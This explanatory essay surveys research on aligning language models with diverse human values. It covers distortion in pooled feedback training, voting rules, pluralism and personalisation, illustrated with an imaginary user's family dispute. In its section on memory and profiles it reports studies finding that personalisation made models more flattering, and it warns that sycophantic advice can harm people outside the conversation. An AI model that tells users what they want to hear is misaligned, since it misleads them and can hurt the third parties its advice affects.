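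Prompting one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Training on such sets worked much better than training on answers sampled separately from 21 models. The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. The method makes more views available, but a model writes the answers, so a "traditional" one might still reflect an outsider's idea of what religious people want to hear. The main test also covered only two broad dimensions of values, and GPT-4o judged which values the models' answers expressed.

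### How much benefit a shared model can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how badly pooled training can serve the average user. They put each person's benefit from an answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and defined distortion as

distortion = best possible average benefit ÷ average benefit achieved

taking the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. To put the blood pressure example on this scale, let A be worth 1/3 and B be worth 0 to each of the 60 people, and let A be worth 0 and B be worth 1 to each of the 40. The average benefit is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so giving everyone A achieves only half of what is possible.

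Gölz and colleagues assume that people sometimes choose the answer that is worse for them, and do so more often when the difference is small. The probability that a person picks answer A over answer B is σ(β × the difference in benefit), where β measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. The frequency of these mistakes therefore gives some information about how much people care which answer they get.

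| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Share choosing A in the example | Distortion no method can avoid | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 45.7% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 45.8% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 9 | 99.99% | 57.2% | 4.50 | 20.3 |

More careful raters can make the pooled result worse. When β is 1 or 3, B gets more votes, because the 60 people have little at stake and often pick B by mistake. When β is 9, nearly everyone picks what is better for them, so the vote no longer reflects that the 40 have more to lose, and A wins.

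The fourth column of the table comes from the formula

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

and the last column is its square. The formula applies when each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers. To prove the limit, Gölz and colleagues imagined a small minority who get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. Everyone else gets a tiny benefit from every answer except that one. With the right group sizes, every comparison is a 50–50 split, so no method can tell which answer is special, even though it has by far the highest average benefit.

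Nash learning, an alternative to reward models, achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in an average comparison. But the guarantee is about the worst case and doesn't protect every minority. In the blood pressure example with β at 9, A beats B, so Nash learning also gives everyone A.

Standard training usually has to keep the model close to the original, which can make it do much worse than the table suggests. Suppose most comparisons are with a popular third answer that the original model almost never gives. The reward model is then fitted mainly to those comparisons and may rank the other two answers in the wrong order. Training can't make the popular answer common enough, so the result depends on that ranking of the other two. In such cases, distortion can grow exponentially with β.

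Recording which judgements came from the same person can help even if the model will give everyone the same answer. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split between strong opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish them, under some assumptions about how preferences relate to the features of answers.

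Another approach is to give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider two equally common types of user and two answers. Each type benefits from a different answer and gets nothing from the other. Any fixed mix of the answers gives an average benefit of 1/2, while giving each type its own answer achieves 1. Their method learns from one comparison per person and from which groups the person belongs to, and these groups can overlap, as age groups and parents do. It matches the limit of Gölz and colleagues within every group at once, and loses almost nothing in a group whose members share a favourite answer. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the method can't improve on that limit.

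They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. For whichever group did worst, the distortion averaged 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning applied to the whole population, and 1.12 when the coffees were served at random. Optimising for the whole population therefore left the worst-served group worse off than chance did. The researchers had chosen the groups after looking at a tenth of the ratings, partly to include groups with unusual tastes. The guarantee covers only a group's average, so a retired driver with Ron's preferences could still get an answer that suits other retired drivers.

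### Choosing a voting rule openly

If training on pooled feedback already works like an election, developers could choose its rules deliberately. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) propose using social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. In one version, several people rank the answers to each prompt, a chosen voting rule combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model learns to predict ratings from facts about the rater. The developer then uses it to predict how a representative sample of the people the system affects would rate the answers, and combines those predictions. A third version simulates such a vote every time a user asks a question.

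The second and third versions depend on the model imitating people based on their attributes. If it makes members of a group too alike or exaggerates the differences between groups, the simulated voters will not vote the way real ones would. The first version avoids this but needs several people's time for every prompt.

The rule used to combine preferences can decide the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and each option comes first under one of three established rules. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a rule for ranking three or more options works for any set of individual rankings, follows unanimous preferences, and compares two options using only people's preferences between those two, then it makes one person a dictator. Developers can therefore use social choice theory to see what they give up with each rule, but they still have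 to choose one themselves.

People may also misreport their preferences to get the result they want. Suppose two raters give an answer 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the developer uses the average, the third rater can lower it from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. Using the median prevents this kind of manipulation, since it stays at 6 either way, but it doesn't reflect how much the third rater dislikes the answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda counting also gives raters reasons to misreport.

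Halpern and colleagues point out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, but a reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged. The model scores answers using a limited set of features, so changing one answer's score also changes others. As a result, some reward models can rank answer B above answer A even when every rater prefers A. A voting rule that works on paper may therefore fail in training. The limit that Gölz and colleagues proved also applies to every voting rule that gets one comparison per person.

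Conitzer and colleagues suggest that groups who disagree strongly could have separate AI systems. But they warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and create systems that conflict with each other. Separate systems also don't help a government that needs one system for all its citizens.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Developers don't have to reduce disagreement to a single winner. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to be pluralistic:

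- Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.
- Steerable pluralism means faithfully following a stated perspective, such as a value, a school of thought or the outlook of a group.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population does.

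Wu and Bodhwani illustrate Overton, steered and distributional answers with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton answer sets out the main positions. A steered answer might follow an instruction to prioritize access for people with limited mobility. If 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change, a distributional model gives these answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

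The methods in earlier sections suit these aims to different degrees.

| Aim | Personas | Individual profile | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the range of reasonable views | Can suggest views, but people must confirm that anyone holds them | Not needed, and may narrow the range | Possible if training rewards covering several views |
| Follow a stated perspective | Possible, with a risk of stereotyping | Possible if the profile includes the person's view | Possible if the model still follows instructions that most raters would dislike |
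| Match a population's shares | Only with many personas in the right proportions and accurate answers | Not possible with one person's profile | Difficult, because optimisation favours the highest-scoring answer |

A single shared model can present several perspectives, not only the one the majority prefers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes training one small model to do this, whereas earlier work combined the output of separate models for different communities. But somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that choosing the range of views poorly can create false balance.

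Giving each answer in proportion to its share of the population is useful for simulating a survey but often serves individuals poorly. In the car-free streets example, residents would on average get an answer that matches their own view 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Always giving the most popular answer would match the views of 50% of residents.

Developers also have to name the people they claim to represent, because raters can differ from users. In the blood pressure example, 60% of the raters took no tablets. If only 30% of the eventual users take none, a model trained on those raters serves a minority of its users. Naming only a broad population can also hide errors. In the example of the drivers and teachers, the model matched the overall average but was wrong about both groups.

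Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics. Of these, 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a real population to compare the model with. Only four of the 29 addressed Overton pluralism, all for a population as a whole. None tested whether a model covered the range of views within a country or a smaller group.

Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as a goal related to pluralism but not a kind of it, whereas Sorensen and colleagues list customisation among the main uses of steerable pluralism. A model can meet one goal without meeting the other. If Ron, a retired bus driver, asks about car-free streets, a personalised model might correctly predict from his background and past choices that he wants to hear about bus routes, and leave out what the change would mean for cyclists or shopkeepers. He might rate that answer highly, but it would not show him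 where other residents disagree.

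## Whether a model should follow its user, a group or society

Knowing what each person prefers doesn't settle whose preferences a model should serve when they conflict. The model could follow at least four things: the user, the user's group, principles that a whole society could accept, or the user's considered interests, meaning what the user would want on reflection or what is actually good for them.

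A family dispute shows how these answers differ. Ruth, another imaginary user, has a younger sister who has moved in with her boyfriend. Their mother wants the family to stop visiting the couple until they marry. Ruth asks an assistant to help her write a message telling her sister that she will stop visiting, but adds that she isn't sure this is right. The assistant's notes from earlier conversations list a "traditional religious background" for Ruth, because she once asked for help with a church newsletter and once mentioned that her parents don't allow alcohol at home.

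The notes may be accurate without showing what Ruth believes. She might think her faith requires her to obey her mother, or that it requires her to stand by her sister. Or she might have stopped believing years ago and edit the newsletter as a favour.

### Six goals for an assistant

Even "following the user" can mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six goals that an AI system could have.

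| Goal | What the assistant does for Ruth | Where this can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Writes the message exactly as requested | The wording of a request can miss what she wants |
| Expressed intentions | Writes a message that avoids a permanent break, if that is what she means | She may intend something unwise or unkind |
| Revealed preferences | Gives the kind of advice she has chosen before | Choices can reflect habit, addiction or low expectations |
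| Informed preferences | Gives the advice she would want if she were rational and informed | Somebody has to guess what that is, and informed people can still wish others harm |
| Interests or well-being | Recommends what is objectively best for her | What is best for her may wrong her sister |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, as Ruth or her society defines it | Ruth, her mother and her society may define it differently |

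Gabriel favours the last goal, in the form of principles, because principles can combine the other goals. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle lets people do as they wish unless they harm someone else. An assistant that followed it would do what Ruth asks unless that would harm her sister.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to put into practice. It instead defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely a means to something else. A developer can then ask people about choices they based on their values. Ruth might describe an earlier quarrel in which she put honesty ahead of keeping the peace. That would be better evidence of what she cares about than the newsletter, though people can misremember their motives or describe them too favourably.

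### Following the user

The best argument for following the user is that a model with no information about her still follows somebody else's preferences. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, call the usual arrangement the "tyranny of the crowdworker", since feedback typically came from fewer than 100 people who worked under guidelines written by a few developers. In their example, the WebGPT system described mainly Western and American customs when asked what a wedding looks like. An assistant advising Ruth likewise applies a moral view if it assumes that adults may live with whomever they like and that a mother's disapproval is old-fashioned. Ruth didn't choose that view, but she has to live with the results of the advice.

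One objection is that people have preferences about how others should live. Gabriel points out that counting such preferences automatically can restrict other people's freedom, and that some preferences are malicious. If Ruth's mother were the user, an assistant that simply followed her preferences might help her put pressure on both daughters. One reply is the harm principle, which limits what an assistant may do for anyone. But it doesn't settle Ruth's own request, because she has every right to stay away from her sister, even though doing so could hurt her sister a great deal.

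Another objection to following users is that it reinforces what they already think. Kirk and colleagues warn of feedback loops in which a person's preferences determine what they see, and what they see strengthens those preferences. Defenders of the user can reply that respect for autonomy is a reason to mention alternatives, because users can't make a choice of their own if the assistant hides them.

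Autonomy is a stronger reason to follow what users tell an assistant than what it infers about them. Kirk and colleagues distinguish explicit signals, such as stated preferences, from implicit ones, such as patterns in a person's prompts, and note that people consciously take part only in giving the explicit kind. An assistant that gives Ruth advice based on her church's teaching respects her choice if she asked for it, but makes the choice for her if it inferred from a newsletter that she would want it. Explicit feedback takes effort, however, and Kirk and colleagues point out that minorities may have to give more of it because the default suits them worst.

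Ruth may also have no settled preference to follow. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people sometimes cannot rank two options because the values involved don't share a common scale. A reward model gives every answer a number, so it always produces a ranking, even for someone torn between her mother and her sister. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scoring options this way for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost, but not for an assistant that helps with someone's whole life.

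### Following the user's group

Communities also have a claim to be followed when training on pooled judgements ignores their views. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of annotators judging whether a text is harmful. If most annotators don't notice a certain kind of antisemitic phrase, a model trained on their majority view will reproduce it. A developer could instead choose annotators from the people the harm affects most, or even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Fairness can justify this, and so can accuracy, because those people often know more about the harm.

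Religious users could make a similar case. In the five-country study of people's preferred values, nearly all the English answers from 21 models leaned towards secular values. A developer who consulted religious people could learn which advice they consider insulting, which words they use for their obligations, and which options a secular adviser would overlook. For Ruth, one such option might be asking a minister whom both her mother and sister trust.

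Deciding who speaks for the group is harder. Clergy, parents and young adults in one congregation may disagree about unmarried couples, and a model that adopts the official position sides with whoever has the authority to state it. Ruth's sister comes from the same background, so if the assistant applied "the community's values" to the dispute, it would use her own community against her. Gabriel similarly argues that widespread support across a whole society doesn't make an oppressive practice permissible.

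Group labels also sort people without their consent. Kirk and colleagues list "essentialism and profiling" among the risks of personalisation and see a threat to people's freedom to define their own identity. Wu and Bodhwani conclude that attributes such as age or country are best used to define a population and check how well a model represents it. They also conclude that developers shouldn't assume a group has one canonical viewpoint.

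Defenders of groups can accept much of this and still give groups a role. A developer can consult a community about harms and language without assigning its views to each member. A community can also run its own model, which people choose to use. Kirk and colleagues compare such a model to an off-the-shelf suit, and individual personalisation to a tailored one. Being able to choose matters morally as well as practically, because Ruth can leave a church-run assistant if she dislikes its advice, but can't easily leave a category that a general assistant has put her in without telling her. Ruth's choice doesn't protect her sister, who receives the message whichever assistant Ruth uses.

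### Following principles that everyone could accept

Any assistant that helps with a family dispute also affects people who aren't using it. Ziems and colleagues call such people indirect stakeholders and give the example of patients whose doctors use a language model to take notes. They suggest that designers ask who is poorly represented in design decisions and who is most likely to suffer harm. Ruth's sister would fit both descriptions, because the assistant has only Ruth's account of the quarrel.

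Society also has an interest in shared facts. Kirk and colleagues worry that personalised models could divide people into groups that trust only information from their own side. If Ruth asks whether couples who live together before marriage are more likely to separate, the assistant can adapt its vocabulary and examples to her. But if it gives religious and secular users different figures, they no longer have shared facts to argue from. Choosing which facts to mention also reflects values, which is a reason to mention more of the relevant facts but doesn't justify changing them.

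One way to include everybody is to add up their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the usual theoretical argument, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that the AI system and all the people have preferences that meet the standard axioms of expected utility, that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. The system's utility U must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

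U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here x is an outcome, and the weights w are the same for every outcome. The theorem does not specify the weights. To see how much the weights matter, suppose we could measure how good each option is for the three women.

| Option | Ruth | Sister | Mother | Sum | Sum if the mother counts double | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth stops visiting | 3 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 21 | 0 |
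| Ruth keeps visiting | 8 | 9 | 1 | 18 | 19 | 1 |
| The sisters meet somewhere else | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 4 |

If everyone's wishes count equally, Ruth should keep visiting. If the family's tradition gives a mother's wishes twice the weight, Ruth should stop. Under a rule that favours whoever does worst, the visits should take place somewhere else. So three people who want to take everyone into account can still disagree about what Ruth should do.

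The figures themselves are also doubtful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that comparing benefits between people always needs a further moral justification. Developers can also confuse different kinds of preference. If most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, that shows what would please them, but not what they would think is right once they had considered the copyright holders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving those holders a veto. Adding scores can also count the same wish twice. Part of Ruth's reason for staying away may be that her mother wants her to. If Ruth's score includes this concern, adding her mother's score counts the mother's wish again.

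Gabriel therefore asks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all regard as fair. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not count on persuading everyone else by evidence and reason, so building that theory into AI would impose it on those who disagreed.

A model could follow an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people accept for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which some people support because they believe life is sacred and others because rights promote welfare. But the most widely supported rights mostly forbid things. They would rule out helping Ruth's mother threaten anyone, but don't show whether Ruth should visit her sister. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy. The documents disagreed about what the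 principles meant, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

Another approach is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own position or beliefs. Someone who might turn out to be Ruth, her sister or her mother has no reason to favour any of them. Harsanyi used a similar idea to argue for giving everyone equal weight, assuming that people are neutral about risk. Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil might instead favour the worst-off.

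Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the veil of ignorance in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants who didn't know their position chose principles that prioritise the worst-off more often than those who did, and endorsed them more often on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference, rather than political orientation or attitudes to risk. The studies show that the veil changes what people choose, but not whether they choose correctly. It is also easier to keep people from knowing their role in an experiment than to have them set aside a lifelong religious belief.

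In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling apply the idea of fairness to existing AI systems. Developers often aim for assistants that follow human intentions or are helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling argue that these aims give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and have the wrong kind of justification because they overlook the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. They propose that AI should follow principles produced by a fair process. On this view, even if Ruth likes the message the assistant helped write, the developer should also be able to defend the assistant's rules to her sister.

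Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour agreement, but on separate standards for each role an AI system fills. They think that trying to satisfy humanity's combined preferences with one system would be impossibly complex and would concentrate power. They instead propose many systems, each subject to norms negotiated by the people concerned, much as drivers follow rules of the road while travelling to different places.

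People may not reach an agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers can sometimes use norms that people would probably accept if they negotiated, and that disagreement matters less when a system has little effect on outsiders. People can then use different systems. This works for Ruth's reading list but not for her message, which affects two people outside the conversation. Relying on hypothetical agreement also lets the developer guess what those people would accept, and the guess may be as inaccurate as a persona.

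Even when people agree on principles, someone has to apply them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial part of the preference data used to train models. For example, "respect the user's choices" and "avoid harm to others" conflict over Ruth's message. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators who face such cases to judges and argues that they currently have too much unexamined freedom. It proposes ways to measure how they rank principles in practice, so that outsiders can at least see the ranking. Without such checks, a published list of principles can make a system look more ethical than it is.

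*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* recommends making AI accountable to the people its decisions affect, instead of involving more people in training. Its example to follow is public health officials, who are unelected but whose decisions people usually accept. Elected bodies oversee these officials indirectly, and the officials can give reasons that others can challenge. An assistant could give Ruth its reasons in the same way, but her sister may never learn about the advice, which would make it much harder for her to challenge.

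### Following the user's considered interests

People's preferences may be a poor guide to what is good for them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. An adaptive preference is one that a person has adjusted to limited options. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may become reconciled to deprivation and so want less than they deserve. If Ruth has never been able to disagree with her mother without losing her home or income, her wish to keep the peace may show only what she has learned to expect.

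An assistant could therefore aim at Ruth's well-being. Gabriel argues that people disagree less about what well-being consists of than about which goals it is rational to pursue, since most accept that health, security, education, autonomy and close relationships are good for a person. An assistant with this aim would not help someone harm themselves just because they asked. But the list includes both autonomy and close relationships, and Ruth may have to give up some of one to keep the other.

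The danger is paternalism. A developer who considers religious obedience unhealthy could classify Ruth's deference as an adaptive preference and have the assistant talk her out of it. Another developer could decide that living without religion is bad for her. Both would claim to know her interests better than she does. The concept applies equally to a secular employee who has stopped wanting free evenings because the job never allowed them, so an assistant that raises it only with religious users is following a stereotype.

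Using the preferences the user would have if she were better informed avoids some of this, because she sets the goals and the assistant corrects only her facts and reasoning. If she wrongly believes that her sister wants no contact, the correction may change her mind. However, as Gabriel notes, a fully informed person can still be unkind. Full information also doesn't settle what to do when people's values change.

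Suppose Ruth becomes more or less devout over the next five years. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that neither change would necessarily make her better informed, so there is no neutral way to choose between the present Ruth and the future one. An assistant that serves only her current preferences may also influence what she wants later. Adding up the preferences of all her past and future selves would require deciding how much weight to give each, as it would with the members of her family.

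Regret is a similarly limited guide. If Ruth sends the message and later wishes she hadn't, her regret is evidence that she acted against her considered wishes. But she might also have regretted defying her mother, and she can experience only one outcome. The assistant can still point out that she could wait and send the message next month, but can't unsend it once it's sent.

One reply to the charge of paternalism is that the assistant can help Ruth consider her interests without deciding what they are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest that a good assistant should be uncertain about what a person wants and cautious about applying preferences from one context to another. It should recognise that some choices are hard and help the person make an informed decision without claiming to know the best option. It should let the person's values develop without manipulating them, and it should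 respect other people. The assistant might ask Ruth what she hopes will happen with her sister, mention alternatives to a complete break, and write the message if she still wants it.

This answer combines parts of all four positions but leaves some disagreements unresolved. Some users who asked only for a message will find even one question intrusive, while others will feel abandoned by an assistant that stays neutral. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society has to decide together what good assistance is, which brings back the question of which principles would be fair.

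### What memory and profiles do to advice

These arguments partly depend on facts. If profiles make models sycophantic, so that they tell people what they want to hear, then a model that seems to follow its user may instead be reinforcing her first reaction. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* provides some evidence of this. Profiles and memories made the models it tested more flattering and their responses less varied. The paper measured what the models wrote but not how people responded to it.

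*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined people's responses in conversations much like Ruth's. For five days, 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a language model about their relationships, on topics such as setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. One group's model had no information about them, and another's had summaries of its earlier conversations with them. For the third group, Gemini 3.1 Pro turned each person's answers to a long questionnaire into a profile, which the model saw every day.

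Participants in the two personalised groups clearly noticed that the model knew about them, but on most measures they differed little from the third group. They didn't feel significantly closer to the model, find it more useful or report more regret about sharing information. All three groups felt closer to the model as the days passed, so repeated use seems to have mattered more than personalisation.

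After the first session, both personalised groups said they were less likely to accept and act on the advice, by about 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The memory group's model had no memories yet, but it had instructions to personalise its answers, so the instructions may explain some of the difference. The gap narrowed over the following days, most clearly in the questionnaire group.

Memory may also have made people more open in other ways. The number of personal details participants revealed grew faster in the memory group, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. In a separate task at the end, this group accepted more of the model's plausible suggestions than the group without personalisation, but no more of its impossible ones. These results were exploratory and weren't corrected for the number of tests, so they need repeating.

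Participants with no personalisation or with memory also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while the questionnaire group stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show how much of the decline chatbots caused. If they did cause some of it, that matters for Ruth, because her aunt or minister knows her sister and can ask to hear the sister's side.

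Akbulut and colleagues did not measure whether personalisation made the advice more sycophantic, and a participant may find advice appropriate because it agrees with her. They designed the experiment to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could also have missed smaller ones, and five days of assigned topics may not resemble years of ordinary use. They warn that a sycophantic model with access to a user's worldview could do more harm than either feature alone. They also cite experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to act considerately in conflicts with others, so flattering a user may harm someone else, like Ruth's sister.

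A developer could test for this by having the assistant answer Ruth's request with and without the note about her background, and then respond to the same dispute as her sister and her mother would each describe it. The assistant is sycophantic if it supports whoever is asking, and it is stereotyping if it recommends obedience only when the note is present. The developer should test answers the assistant actually generates, because Razeghi shows that audits of a fixed set of responses can miss failures when a model in use produces a different mix.

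### Who sets the limits

Users can already partly control how a model responds to them through ChatGPT's "custom instructions" and Gemini's "personal context", and both systems can draw on what users have shared before. But as Ziems and colleagues point out, most users have little influence over how developers design these systems, including which settings exist.

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits, in which a lower tier can never override a higher one. At the top, laws forbid certain content, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own rules. One company might allow a model to take far-left or far-right positions, while another might permit only moderate ones. Users decide the rest, such as style, reading level and what the model remembers.

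In Ruth's case, the law settles little and she can choose the tone. The hard questions are in the middle tier, where a company has to decide whether its assistant may reason from scripture as if it were true, whether it should mention the sister's point of view without being asked, and whether a user can switch that off. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that companies may base such decisions on business ethics or community norms, but also on strategy or profit. They also show that political philosophers share no single standard. Mill might accept any personalisation that harms nobody else, whereas Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas might require it to serve the common good.

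Competition between companies gives users some choice, but it may also reward the assistant that agrees with them most. It does even less for people who are affected but aren't customers. These limits strengthen the case for companies to publish and justify their rules, as Gabriel and Keeling's view requires, and for independent checks on how the rules work in practice.

Users also need a way to challenge what an assistant assumes about them. Akbulut and colleagues recommend making it easy for people to find and remove personal information they have shared. The same should apply to what the assistant infers, since Ruth never described herself as traditional. If she could see the note, she could delete it, correct it or limit it to questions about the newsletter.

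### What each method assumes about Ruth

A developer who chooses a method of personalisation also partly chooses among the moral positions, often without discussing them.

| Method | Whose values the model uses | What this means for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Persona of a "traditional religious woman" | Those the model associates with such women | It may assume that she wants to obey her mother |
| Demographic profile | Those the model associates with her attributes | The facts are true, but her views are still a guess |
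| Individual profile | Her own, as far as she has expressed them | It helps if she has talked about her family, and little if she has discussed only newsletters |
| Learned user representation | Those implied by her past choices | It may get the tone right without any evidence about her sister |
| Pooled fine-tuning | Those of the people who judged the training answers | She gets their idea of good advice |

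The persona has the weakest moral justification of the five. It replaces Ruth's values with those a group supposedly holds, so the model isn't following her. The model isn't following the group either, since no member has approved the description, and models often describe groups as outsiders see them. A developer who wants to respect religious users could therefore give them an outsider's idea of religion. This objection is weaker when Ruth picks the persona herself, for instance by asking how a priest in her church would see the matter.

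An individual profile is a better basis for following the user than a synthetic persona. A learned representation of the user corresponds to Gabriel's revealed preferences and has the same weaknesses. If Ruth has always picked the reassuring answer, a model fitted to her choices will favour reassurance even now, when she has said she is unsure. Neither method represents her sister, and neither can distinguish a preference Ruth would endorse from one she has merely become used to.

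Critics sometimes underrate the case for pooled fine-tuning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they personally like it. Their judgements can therefore teach a model the standards of a good assistant, including consideration for third parties. A record of Ruth's own choices would not supply those standards. This works only if the annotators understand the people concerned and apply the standards in a way others can check.

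A developer can therefore use different sources for different parts of the answer. Shared standards can govern honesty and the treatment of Ruth's sister, while Ruth's own words determine the message's aim and tone. Her background gives the assistant a reason to ask whether her faith matters to this decision, but not to assume the answer.
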